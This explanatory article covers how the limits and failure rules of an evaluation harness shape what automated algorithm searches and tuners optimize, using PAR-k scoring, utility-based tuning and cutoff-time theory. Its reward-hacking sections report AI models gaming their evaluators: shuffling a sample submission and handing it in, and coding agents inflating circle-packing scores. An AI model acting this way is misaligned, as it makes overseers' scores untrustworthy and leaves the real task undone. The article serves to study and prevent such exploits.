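# How the limits of an automated evaluator become part of what a search optimizes

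## How an automated search scores its candidates

An automated search for algorithms proposes many candidates (versions of a program, or settings for one program), runs each of them, and keeps the ones that score best. Engineers use such searches to speed up logic solvers and data centres, and mathematicians use them to look for large or dense constructions. The score comes from another program, the evaluator. Whoever writes the evaluator has to make practical decisions, such as how long to wait for a slow candidate, how much memory to allow, which test inputs to use, and what to record when a candidate crashes. Few people think of these decisions as goals, but they affect the score, so they become part of what the search optimizes.

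An automated search proposes candidates, runs and scores them, keeps the better ones, and repeats. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simplest version, in which a language model writes several modified copies of the best program so far, the search scores them, and the next round begins from whichever program now scores highest. More elaborate systems keep an archive of good programs and sometimes modify a lower-scoring one for variety. Gupta and colleagues compared 30 such schemes on 12 combinations of model and problem. None was reliably better than the rest, and the elaborate ones often did worse than simpler ones.

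### Two families of search

The older family, algorithm configuration, tunes a program's parameters without changing its code. A typical subject is a SAT solver, which decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes the problem as finding the parameter setting that minimizes a measure, usually runtime or error, summed over an instance set (the particular inputs on which the tuner scores candidates). The tuner picks a setting and an instance, runs the solver under a time limit, and records the result. It repeats this until its budget runs out, then returns the best setting found.

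SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration) is a tuner of this kind. It fits a statistical model to the results of its past runs, uses the model to predict which untried settings look promising, and tries those next. *SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source package that also tunes machine-learning models.

In the newer family of methods, a language model writes the candidates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which the user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, and the model repeatedly rewrites one short function in that program. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolves 10 to 20 lines of code, needs an evaluation that finishes within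 20 minutes on one processor, and uses millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, can run one evaluation for hours in parallel, and needs only thousands of samples.

Open-source successors to AlphaEvolve appeared quickly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another. AlphaEvolve itself is now a commercial product. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the customer provides working code and specifies the evaluation metrics, so the customer is responsible for writing a sound evaluator.

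### One candidate's way through the harness

The evaluation harness is the code and machine settings that run a candidate, limit its resources, check its output and turn the result into a score. (Some writers on program search, Gupta and colleagues among them, use "harness" for the rules by which the search picks parents.)

FunSearch has been used to look for cap sets that are as large as possible. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Each candidate is a short Python function that assigns every vector a priority. A fixed program uses these priorities to build the set, adding at each step the highest-priority vector that keeps it a cap set.

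1. Launch. The harness puts the new function into the skeleton and starts the program on an input, here the number of dimensions. A tuner's harness does the equivalent by building a command line out of the parameter setting, the instance, a random seed and the resource limits.
2. Limits. While the program runs, the harness watches its time and memory and stops it if it exceeds either.
3. Output check. The harness tests whether the output is a legal answer at all. For cap sets the skeleton does much of this work, since it never adds a vector that breaks the rule.
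4. Score. The size of the set is the score on that input. The harness then combines the scores on several inputs, for instance by taking their mean.
5. Storage. FunSearch throws away any program that overran a limit or returned invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores.
6. Choice of parents. FunSearch divides its stored programs into separate populations, or islands. For the next prompt it samples two programs from one island, favouring high scores and short code, and the language model writes a new version. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of a good program elsewhere.

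The preference for short code in the last step helps determine which programs are used to produce new ones, even though length is irrelevant to the cap set problem. This is a small example of a pattern that recurs throughout.

Many harnesses also test candidates in stages, so that weak ones use little compute. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that shrink the KV cache, which holds a language model's intermediate results for the text it has read. Their first real test used 2% of a benchmark and required a score of 45. Only 30 to 40% of the candidates that reached this test passed. A rule that would have scored well on the full benchmark but failed on that small sample was not recorded in the archive.

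### Six ways a run can end

FunSearch discards a program whether it runs too slowly, uses too much memory or gives an illegal answer. This may be enough for the search, but anyone judging the harness needs to distinguish the three cases.

| Outcome | What happened | Likely confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The candidate finished within its limits and its output passed a sound check | None, if the check really is sound |
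| Wrong | The candidate finished, but its answer is false or illegal | Looks correct where the harness checks nothing |
| Timed out | The candidate was still running at the time limit, κ | Looks like a crash if the harness records only that the process died |
| Out of memory | The candidate needed more than the memory limit | Looks like a crash, for the same reason |
| Crashed | The candidate stopped on an error of its own | Looks like a very fast run if the harness reads only the clock |
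| Evaluator failure | The harness, the machine or the file system went wrong | Can look like any of the others |

Evaluator failure is the easiest to overlook because the harness labels it as something else. Eggensperger and colleagues traced one case in a published comparison of SMAC with a rival tuner. Because of a typo, the code that read the solver's output for SMAC recorded every successful run on an unsatisfiable formula as a timeout. About half of the instances were unsatisfiable, so SMAC was tuning on false results for all of them, while the rival, which did not use that code, received correct ones.

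### Stated and effective objective

The stated objective is what the designer says the search should achieve. The effective objective is the function the search really maximizes, with every limit, failure rule and instance choice included. (A search that minimizes a cost maximizes its negative, so the definition covers tuners too.)

An experiment by Eggensperger and colleagues shows how a search's stated objective can differ from its effective one. They used SMAC to tune 75 parameters of the solver Clasp on puzzles called N-Rooks. The stated objective was to make Clasp fast on N-Rooks. The effective objective was the average runtime on 484 particular puzzles under a 300-second limit, with each run that hit the limit counted as 3,000 seconds. Clasp's default setting solved 82% of the puzzles in time. The 18% it failed on added 540 seconds to its average, while the solved ones could have added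 at most 246. A setting that solved a few of the failed puzzles could therefore beat one that was quicker on everything else. A user of Clasp may well want that, but it is a different goal from making Clasp fast, and it results from the time limit and the penalty.

Designers often learn what a search is actually optimizing only by examining its results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints and reward landscapes that led to valid solutions.

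### Shaped solutions and exploits

Two different things can go wrong when the objectives diverge. One is a shaped solution: a valid solution whose form or ranking depends on a harness setting that nobody chose as a goal. In an invented example, a delivery company searches for a program that plans van routes. The harness allows ten seconds per instance, a limit that a programmer typed in on the first day. One candidate finds a decent route in two seconds. Another finds routes that are 5% shorter but needs forty seconds, so the harness stops it every time and the search drops it. The winner is a good route planner, but its ranking depends on the ten-second limit.

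Suppose the harness adds up the length of each route but never checks that the van visits every address. A candidate that leaves out the remote farms will beat every planner that makes all the stops. Such a candidate is an evaluator exploit, meaning that it scores well because of a fault in the harness and does not do the stated task.

Adding a proper check to the harness makes an exploit worthless, whereas a longer time limit leaves the quick planner valid and only lowers its rank. An exploit therefore means the harness needs repair, but when a solution is shaped by the time limit, somebody has to decide whether that limit suits the intended use. Ten seconds is sensible if a dispatcher waits at the screen, but too short if the company plans overnight.

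Some candidates fall in between. For example, a planner might count the stops, plan properly if there are 500 or fewer, and otherwise return the addresses in the order they arrived, which scores badly but better than a timeout. Every route is legal and complete. Whether this planner does the stated task depends on how good a route has to be to count as planned, which the company never specified. Inspecting the code won't settle that, so the designer has to add the missing standard to the objective.

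Much of this is usually called "reward hacking". The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model's weights change in response to a reward, and it means that the model exploits the reward function instead of doing the intended task. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports an example from training on machine-learning problems, in which models randomly shuffled the sample submission and handed it in as their solution. In program search, the weights usually stay fixed and the score only decides which programs survive, but writers use the term there too. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) also uses the term "evaluation hacking". Both terms fit evaluator exploits, but they don't fit shaped solutions well. The quick route planner, for example, doesn't evade anything, so a reviewer who looks only for reward hacking won't flag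 it.

### Why a search finds what a tester misses

An automated search is more likely than a person to meet a fault in the harness, partly because it tries far more candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a particular fault, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. A person who tries 20 programs by hand has a 0.2% chance of meeting it. A search on FunSearch's scale, with a million samples, would meet it about a hundred times.

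Eggensperger and colleagues point out that developers test solvers thoroughly at their default settings, which misses bugs that occur only in rare combinations of parameter values. The SAT solver Riss has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ possible settings, even after rounding to discrete values. A tuner spends nearly all its time in parts of this space that no developer has tested.

During selection, an automated search keeps the highest-scoring candidate and generates new ones from it, even when the score is so high that a person would be suspicious. Poudel and colleagues documented this in a search whose candidates had to pick the k most important entries of the cache and discard the rest. In two of four runs, an edit deleted the five characters that cut the list down to k entries. The program then kept everything and compressed nothing, but the harness did not check the length of the list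 and gave it 95.6, the score of an uncompressed model. With the missing characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a full test at 88% compression. The same deletion appeared in a longer run, where the resulting program displaced a legitimate one that had scored about 90.7. Selection would normally eliminate such an error at once, but here the evaluator ranked the faulty program highest in the population, so the outcome doesn't require any plan to exploit the evaluator.

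A more capable model can produce candidates that exploit the evaluator more often. Ishibashi and colleagues had coding agents pack 26 circles into a square, where the best valid score is about 2.636, and had a second agent inspect the results. The inspector flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates as hacks, and 16.6% when the agents could consult the record of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the smaller model's candidates. The experiment covered only one task, with two runs per condition, and the inspector was the smaller model itself, which might fail to recognize its own hacks. But the runs without an inspector showed a similar difference. The stronger model's top raw score exceeded 10¹⁰, while the smaller model's stayed at a legitimate 2.636.

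Breeding makes the problem worse, because 70% of parents in that experiment came from the top fifth of the population, but the problem also arises without it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling often matches evolutionary search at a fraction of the cost. Drawing thousands of independent samples and keeping the highest-scoring one selects just as strongly. Some developers exploit this effect deliberately. A tuner that minimizes runtime and ignores crashes will typically find a setting that crashes quickly, which, as Eggensperger and colleagues note, makes it a fast way to find bugs.

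## Writing out the whole score, failures included

A designer can find out what a search will optimize by writing the effective objective as one formula before the search starts. When the aim is a short runtime, the formula looks like this, and lower is better:

J(c) = (1/N) × [s(c, 1) + s(c, 2) + … + s(c, N)]

Here c is a candidate, N is the number of instances in the instance set, and s(c, i) is the score of the candidate's run on instance i. The harness settings enter through s, which needs a value for each way a run can end. With κ for the time limit and M for the memory limit, the values are:

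| How the run ended | s(c, i) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer after t seconds, within κ and M | t |
| Still running at κ | F_time |
| Needed more memory than M | F_memory |
| Crashed | F_crash |
| Wrong answer | F_wrong |

The F values are in seconds. If the designer doesn't choose them, they take whatever defaults a programmer left in the code. An evaluator failure gets no value, because it carries no information about the candidate, and the harness should repeat the run. Crashes and wrong answers raise separate problems, but some harnesses treat a missing answer as a timeout. *AutoSAT* (2024), which uses a language model to optimize SAT solvers, does this.

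*ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009), which presents a tuner of that name, defines a configuration problem to include the time limit κ and the statistic that combines the costs of many runs into one number. Changing κ creates a different problem, possibly with a different best setting. The choice of statistic also matters. In preliminary experiments, Hutter and colleagues minimized the median runtime and got settings that timed out on a large share of the instances, though always less than half. Minimizing the mean gave more robust settings.

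Some factors that affect selection are not part of J. For example, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs as parents. The designer should list these factors next to the formula.

### PAR-k and the price of a timeout

The usual way to fill in F_time is penalized average runtime, or PAR-k. It is the mean runtime over all instances, with every run that hits the time limit counted as k × κ seconds. ParamILS used k = 10. The SAT Competition, an annual contest between SAT solvers, uses k = 2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds, according to its *Competition Tracks* rules. If a solver fails on a fraction f of the instances and averages m seconds on the rest, then

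PAR-k = (1 − f) × m + f × k × κ

Suppose two invented solvers each run on 100 instances. Solver A takes 5 seconds on 90 of them and never solves the other 10. Solver B takes 60 seconds on all 100. A's score is 4.5 + 0.1 × k × κ. B's score is 60 if κ is above 60 seconds, and k × κ if it is below.

| κ | PAR-1 (A / B) | PAR-2 (A / B) | PAR-10 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 9.5 / 50 | 14.5 / 100 | 54.5 / 500 |
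| 100 s | 14.5 / 60 | 24.5 / 60 | 104.5 / 60 |
| 300 s | 34.5 / 60 | 64.5 / 60 | 304.5 / 60 |
| 1,000 s | 104.5 / 60 | 204.5 / 60 | 1,004.5 / 60 |

B overtakes A at κ = 555 seconds under PAR-1, at 277.5 seconds under PAR-2, and at 60 seconds under PAR-10, the shortest limit at which B can solve anything. If the harness drops unsolved runs from the average, A scores 5 and beats B at every limit long enough for A to finish. This rule is dangerous in a search because a candidate that solved only the easiest instance would beat both solvers.

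We can check whether k matters without new runs. PAR-k equals PAR-1 plus (k − 1) × κ × f, where κ is the cutoff time and f is the fraction of runs that time out, so a candidate with both a lower PAR-1 and fewer timeouts has the lower PAR-k for every k ≥ 1. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10 for three methods on 240 instances, and the methods rank in the same order on all three scores. They solved 89, 175 and 213 instances, and the one that solved the most also had the lowest PAR-1, so no k ≥ 1 could have changed which method came first, though a different κ could have.

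Scoring rules also influence what people build. *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) describes a contest that ranked programs by the number of benchmarks they solved, with a limit of 600 seconds per benchmark. One entry, Drifters, spent a fixed 100 seconds preprocessing every benchmark, which did not lower its score as long as it finished in time. Drifters fell when the organizers recomputed the ranking with PAR-2, and they said it would not have used fixed-time preprocessing under that rule.

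Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, where language-model agents rewrote entire SAT solvers over 70 cycles. While the main feedback was the number of instances solved, the agents mostly improved performance on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the feedback also included PAR-2 and the number solved within several shorter times, they turned to speed on satisfiable formulas. Several parts of the feedback changed together, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the shift fits the paper's analysis, which found that satisfiable formulas carry slightly more weight in PAR-2. Yu and colleagues had withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 because they feared the agents would find tricks that improved only the competition score.

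The same article shows why writing out the formula is safer than just naming the score. It calls the score PAR-2 but counts a timeout as 5,000 seconds. With a 5,000-second limit, that would be PAR-1, since PAR-2 counts a timeout as 10,000 seconds.

The reversal can be extreme. In *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022) discuss six meta-solvers, programs that choose among several solvers, on 15 sets of problems. A score built on PAR-10 ranked a system called ASAP first and a random forest last. The MiniZinc Challenge's scoring rule, which gives points on each instance for beating other entrants, ranked the random forest first and ASAP last. ASAP solved more instances, but the random forest was faster on 11,983 and slower on only 3,618. Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP the better system, but under the MiniZinc rule the random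 forest stayed ahead until they treated time differences of more than 100 seconds as ties.

### From a user's preferences to a score

In 2009 the organizers of the SAT Competition asked whether a solver that needs 100 seconds in total for 100 instances is better than one that needs 1,000 seconds for the same 100 but solves one more. They thought the answer probably depends on the user. Under PAR-k, the slower solver wins if k times the time limit κ, minus its time on the extra instance, is more than 900 seconds. It therefore always wins under the current competition rules and always loses under PAR-2 with a 100-second limit.

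Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) quote this puzzle in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* and propose starting from what the user wants. They argue that average runtime is an inadequate measure. Suppose algorithm A solves 99 of 100 problems in one second each and is still running on the last after 10 days, while algorithm B has run for 10 days on every problem without solving any. Nearly everyone would choose A, but B could have the lower average if it was about to finish every problem and A needed another century for its last one.

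They describe an algorithm by its distribution of runtimes, allow the time limit itself to be uncertain, and put six conditions on a user's preferences:

1. Transitivity: a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. Monotonicity: if A is better than B, the user prefers a lottery between them that gives A the higher chance.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
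4. Independence: replacing each possible outcome of an algorithm with an equally good one leaves the algorithm's value unchanged.
5. Eagerness: always finishing in t seconds is at least as good as any algorithm that never finishes sooner, and at least as bad as any that never takes longer.
6. Relevance: finishing before the limit is strictly better than not finishing.

The first four conditions adapt John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, while Eagerness and Relevance are specific to runtimes. Graham and colleagues prove that a user who meets all the conditions must rank algorithms by the average of a utility p(t, κ). This user would find a certain answer after t seconds exactly as attractive as a gamble that gives an instant answer with probability p(t, κ) and no answer otherwise. The utility is 1 at t = 0, never rises as t grows, stays above zero until κ,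 and is zero from κ onwards. Within these limits, the shape of the curve depends on the user's preferences.

PAR-k fits this form. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) rewrites it as a utility of 1 − t/(k × κ) before the limit and zero afterwards, which ranks solvers identically. Written this way, PAR-k shows its hidden assumption about how much value a late answer keeps. An answer that arrives just before the limit keeps 90% of its value under PAR-10, half under PAR-2 and almost nothing under PAR-1.

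Graham and colleagues object to capped averages (PAR-1) by considering a user who pays for computing time and earns an amount v for each solved problem. If one second of computing costs one unit, the utility of solving a problem in t seconds, before the time limit κ, is (v + κ − t)/(v + κ). PAR-1 is the case v = 0, where an answer has no value, which they call ridiculous. The same algebra gives v = (k − 1) × κ for PAR-k. PAR-10 with a 300-second limit, as in the Clasp experiment described earlier, therefore treats an answer as worth 2,700 seconds of computing. Raising the limit to 600 seconds doubles that value, even though the user has not changed.

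Their case against PAR-1 is less decisive than it sounds, because the same article shows that a sensible user could have the utility PAR-1 implies, 1 − t/κ. This user cares only about meeting a deadline and thinks it equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and κ. PAR-1 suits that person but is a poor choice for someone who is sure of having the full κ.

A penalized score can fall when the limit rises. This can't happen under PAR-1, which counts each run as the smaller of t and κ. With a larger k, a run that would finish just after the limit counts as k × κ, but a slightly longer limit lets it finish and count as only t. In the invented example, raising κ from 59 to 61 seconds drops B's PAR-10 from 590 to 60, while A's rises from 63.5 to 65.5. PAR-k values measured under different limits are therefore not comparable, and a search that raises κ partway through has to score its stored candidates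 again.

When the user does not know the deadline exactly, Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy probability distribution, which assumes the least beyond what the user does know. Each kind of knowledge gives its own curve. The last column shows when B overtakes A in the invented example.

| What the user knows | Utility of an answer after t seconds | B overtakes A when κ₀ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
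| The deadline is exactly κ₀, and speed before it is worthless | 1 before κ₀, then 0 | 60 s |
| The deadline falls somewhere between 0 and κ₀ | 1 − t/κ₀, then 0 | 555 s |
| The deadline is κ₀ on average | e^(−t/κ₀) | 522 s |
| The deadline is at least κ₀, and its order of magnitude is known | 1 up to κ₀, then κ₀/t | 54 s |

The curve in the last row is the Pareto utility, here in the version where doubling the runtime beyond κ₀ halves the value.

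To test whether the choice of utility matters for real solvers, Graham and colleagues took runtimes for 972 settings of the SAT solver minisat on 20,118 instances. They found the best setting under each of four utilities, then scored it under the other three. The best setting was different for each utility. The loss from optimizing the wrong utility ranged from almost nothing to 37%. The largest loss came from optimizing a Pareto utility when the user's true utility was log-Laplace, a related two-sided function. The functions also differed in their parameters, so the shape of the curve may not explain the whole loss. When they ranked the entrants in the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition under different utilities, each utility gave a different top three.

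If one solver has solved at least as many instances as another at every moment, and more at some moment, every user with these preferences should rank it at least as high, whatever their utility function. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown applied this test, called first-order stochastic dominance, to the 2023 SAT Competition. The winner dominated only two of the other solvers, which had placed 8th and 16th. Its first place depended more on the time limit than on the penalty k. With the limit at 5,000 seconds, it stayed first for every k they tried. With k fixed at 2, it lost first place once the limit fell below about 1,000 seconds, and the solver ranked fourth came out best under most shorter limits.

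### Tuners that maximize utility

*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) later built this idea into the search by introducing the first nontrivial tuning procedure that maximizes a user's utility with theoretical guarantees. Utility is easier to estimate than mean runtime because a few extremely long runs can dominate a mean, and a tuner needs a huge number of experiments to rule them out. Utility stays between fixed bounds, and a run that lasts far beyond its usefulness adds almost nothing to it.

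This lets a tuner separate the user's deadline from the cutoff that keeps the experiment to a manageable length. An ordinary harness uses κ for both. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* includes a theorem on how long the cutoff must be. Suppose the user's utility is e^(−t/100), and the designer wants to estimate its average to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Then 666 runs are enough if the harness stops each at about 300 seconds, when an answer has a utility of only 0.05. If it stops them before about 161 seconds, the estimate will be off by at least 0.1 for some algorithms, however many runs it makes.

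*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) automates the choice of cap with a procedure called COUP. COUP starts with short runs and doubles the cap on a setting once the utility that might lie beyond the cap outweighs the statistical noise. The user still specifies the utility.

An improved version of COUP does about as well as SMAC, the tuner used in the Clasp experiment. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown tested both with the same utility function on 80 combinations of solver and instance set. After four days, the results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases, SMAC was clearly ahead in five, and COUP was clearly ahead in four. This comparison also had a time limit set for convenience. The utility function gave value to answers that took up to an hour, but SMAC's runs and the final tests of both tuners stopped at 60 seconds,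 when an answer was still worth 0.27. The experiment therefore doesn't show which tuner is better on instances that need several minutes.

### When a limit belongs to the task

A fair objection is that limits are part of real work. A delivery company has to send its drivers out at some point, with whatever routes it has by then. If the search favours planners that finish in time, it has worked as intended, and calling the result "shaped" makes this good outcome sound like a flaw.

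The objection is right when the limit in the harness matches the conditions of use, but many limits don't. Hutter and colleagues limited each run to five seconds in one group of ParamILS experiments, and explained that this made many tuning runs possible. The limit didn't come from users of those solvers. Memory limits can also depend on the hardware available for testing. The SAT Competition rules allowed each solver 128 GB on the StarExec cluster in 2024 and 30 GB on machines in Munich in 2025, and the 2026 rules allow 32 GB on machines in Karlsruhe. The time limit stayed at 5,000 seconds throughout. The drop in memory from 2024 to 2025 is unlikely to reflect a change in what users of SAT solvers needed.

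A limit can be part of one person's task but not another's. The contest rules defined the task for Drifters, so 100 seconds of preprocessing was a sound decision. Someone who later uses the program on small graphs has to wait those 100 seconds for no benefit.

A limit is part of the goal if exceeding it has a specific consequence outside the experiment, such as the vans leaving without a plan or the device running out of memory and killing the process. If exceeding it only makes the experiment take longer or cost more, the limit is a convenience of the experiment.

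When a limit is part of the goal, the designer should set it according to the conditions of use, including the speed of the machine that will run the result. A convenience limit should be as long as the budget allows, and the designer should score the best candidates again at a longer limit before trusting their order. Often the harness uses a shorter deadline than the real one. If users will wait an hour but the harness stops runs after a minute, the one-hour limit is part of the goal and the one-minute limit is a convenience, and the written formula should include both.

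Not every real deadline is sharp. Graham and colleagues mention a chip manufacturer checking a new design. No particular extra minute would be unacceptable, but managers grow impatient and a competitor may finish first. A utility that falls smoothly over time describes that situation better than any single κ.

The penalty needs the same test as the limit. Suppose the delivery company's planner gets ten minutes on a machine that costs $2 an hour, and after a failure a dispatcher spends $20 worth of time planning by hand. Twenty dollars buys 36,000 seconds of computing. Adding the 600 seconds already wasted, a timeout should count as 36,600 seconds. That is 61 times the limit, so k should be 61 for this company rather than 2 or 10.

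Sometimes nobody knows the conditions in which the result will be used, for instance when it will be an open-source solver. A very long limit isn't neutral, because it always favours B in the invented example. Similarly, a large enough limit can reverse the ranking of optimization solvers. Berthold and Csizmadia (2020) prevent this in *The confined primal integral* by giving exponentially less weight to later parts of the run, but someone still has to decide how quickly the weight falls.

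The designer can also report more than one winner. The PB26 competition, a 2026 contest for solvers that handle constraints over 0/1 variables, made PAR-2 its main ranking and kept the old ranking, by number of solved instances, as a secondary one. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) goes further for algorithms that keep improving a solution until someone stops them. It discards an algorithm only if some other algorithm beats it at every time budget, meaning that the other is more likely than not to be ahead on a random instance. The user chooses among the remaining algorithms once the budget is known.

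A user who has to choose a solver before knowing how much time they will have can look for the one with the smallest possible regret. In the 2023 SAT Competition data, a user unsure whether they will have more or less than 1,000 seconds could take the fourth-ranked solver, which is never far behind the best. The official winner can be considerably worse when time is short.

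## Setting and enforcing the time limit

The time limit determines how much of each run counts towards the score. The candidates that progress fastest at the start are often not the ones that do best in the end, so changing the limit can change the winner even when every run is valid. *On the Impact of the Cutoff Time* (Hall, Oliveto and Sudholt, 2019) proves this for a problem simple enough to work through by hand.

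### How many bits to flip

In the OneMax problem, a solution is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of bits that match a hidden target string. A local search starts from a random string. At each step it flips exactly k bits, chosen at random, and keeps the new string unless it scores lower. The tuner chooses k, from 1 to 5, and the limit κ is measured in steps.

Suppose a fraction p of the bits is wrong. With k = 1, the search picks a wrong bit with probability p and fixes it, so it gains p bits per step on average. With k = 3, it gains one bit if exactly two of the three flipped bits were wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). It gains three bits if all three were wrong, which has probability p³. In every other case it rejects the change. The average gain is

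3p²(1 − p) × 1 + p³ × 3 = 3p²

k = 3 gains more per step than k = 1 only while p, the fraction of wrong bits, exceeds 1/3. A random string starts near p = 1/2, where k = 3 gains 0.75 bits per step and k = 1 gains 0.5. When 1% of the bits are wrong, k = 1 gains a bit every 100 steps, while k = 3 takes about 3,300.

A mean-field estimate, which treats these average gains as a smooth flow, shows which setting is ahead at a given limit. After t steps, the fraction of bits still wrong is ½e^(−t/n) with k = 1 and 1/(2 + 3t/n) with k = 3. The k = 3 search is slow once it reaches p = 1/3, after n/3 steps, but it stays ahead until about t = 0.76n, when the two fractions are equal.

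The setting k = 5 starts faster still, with an average gain of 10p³ − 5p⁴. The even settings never do better than the odd ones just above them. The same estimate therefore gives three different winners, depending on the limit:

| Limit κ | Bits still wrong, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2n steps | 40.9% | 38.5% | 37.4% | k = 5 |
| 0.6n steps | 27.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% | k = 3 |
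| 5n steps | 0.3% | 5.9% | 10.2% | k = 1 |

Hall and colleagues analysed a simple fitness-based tuner that uses such runs. It compares two settings by the number of correct bits at the limit and breaks ties in favour of the one that reached that number first. They proved that if κ is at least 4n, the tuner returns k = 1 with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as n grows. One run per comparison is enough, and on average the tuner first reaches k = 1 within eight comparisons. If κ is at most 0.03n but well above √n, the tuner almost never returns k = 1. In shorter runs, the random starting string matters more than k. The theorems don't cover limits between 0.03n and 4n, where the estimate puts the switch.

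Hall and colleagues describe the result for short limits as the desired one, and it is for a user who must stop after 0.03n steps. It becomes a problem when someone tunes at 0.03n steps and then runs the winning configuration for 5n.

A short limit doesn't always mislead. Hall and colleagues also studied Ridge*, a problem in which the search has to turn a string of zeros into ones strictly from left to right. For each k, the chance of progress stays constant throughout the run, and k = 1 is best at any limit. The fitness-based tuner finds k = 1 even with κ = 1, if each comparison uses n^(3/2) runs. For n = 10,000, that is a million one-step runs per setting, whereas solving the problem once takes about 100 million steps. Short runs can therefore save a lot of computation, but only if the candidate that leads early also leads late, and a designer seldom knows this in advance.

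### When only finished runs count

Hall and colleagues' time-based tuner uses PAR-k instead and counts a run as finished only when it finds the perfect string. If κ is at most (n ln n)/2, this tuner returns a value of k chosen uniformly at random, with a probability that again approaches 1 quickly. The theorem covers OneMax and every other problem whose number of optimal solutions does not exceed a very large bound.

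No setting finishes within the limit, so every run gets the same score and the tuner breaks each tie at random. More runs per comparison only produce more ties, and a different penalty changes every score by the same factor, so neither helps the tuner tell settings apart.

With n = 1,000,000 and κ = 5,000,000, the limit is above 4n, so the fitness-based tuner should find k = 1. But the limit is below (n ln n)/2, which is about 6.9 million, so the time-based tuner should return a random setting. The theorems describe large n, but the estimate for this n agrees, since k = 1 needs about 13.7 million steps on average to finish. At the limit, k = 1 has about 3,400 wrong bits left, k = 3 has 59,000 and k = 5 has 102,000, but all three get the same time-based score because they all time out.

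A designer can recognize this failure if almost every run on an instance in the logs ends at the time limit κ. Such an instance gives the tuner noise or no information, and the final setting may be no better than a random draw. On Ridge*, the time-based tuner has the same problem until κ exceeds n²/2.

### Short-horizon bias

The same effect is well studied in neural-network training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examines automatic methods for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. These methods may need thousands of training runs, so they usually evaluate each learning rate after a few hundred steps or fewer, although the real training will be far longer.

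Wu and colleagues explained the resulting bias with a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss function whose minimum appears to move randomly at each step. The bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A high learning rate makes good progress along the shallow directions but makes the parameters fluctuate with the noise in the steep ones. Lowering the rate reduces these fluctuations, which cuts the loss immediately but slows progress along the shallow directions for the rest of the run.

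A hypothetical bowl-shaped loss with two directions shows the size of the effect. The steep direction has curvature 1, and its apparent minimum jumps with variance 1. The shallow direction has curvature 0.01 and no noise. Training starts at a distance of 1 in the steep direction and 10 in the shallow one, so each contributes 0.5 to a starting loss of 1.

| Learning rate | Steps | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
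| 1 throughout | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 throughout | 10 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 throughout | 500 | 0.21 |
| 1 for 490 steps, then 0.1 | 500 | 0.08 |

A search that scores runs after 10 steps picks the low rate, but over 500 steps, the best of these schedules spends nearly the whole run at the higher rate. Wu and colleagues showed that choosing the best rate for the next step would also be best in the long run if the curvature were the same in every direction or if there were no noise. The bias occurs only when there is both noise and uneven curvature, as there is in most neural-network training.

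In experiments on real networks, Wu and colleagues found that methods with a horizon of 100 steps chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. Training with these rates did much worse than training with a hand-picked fixed rate, and sometimes almost stopped making progress.

Later results are more mixed. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, adjusted the learning rate and other settings during training while looking back only five steps. They acknowledged the risk of short-horizon bias but still improved on randomly chosen settings. They also found that extending the look-back of a related, exact method to all 4,000 training steps did not improve its results. That comparison used small networks and only 30 rounds of adjustment, so although it shows that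 a short horizon can be good enough, it does not show that the bias has gone away.

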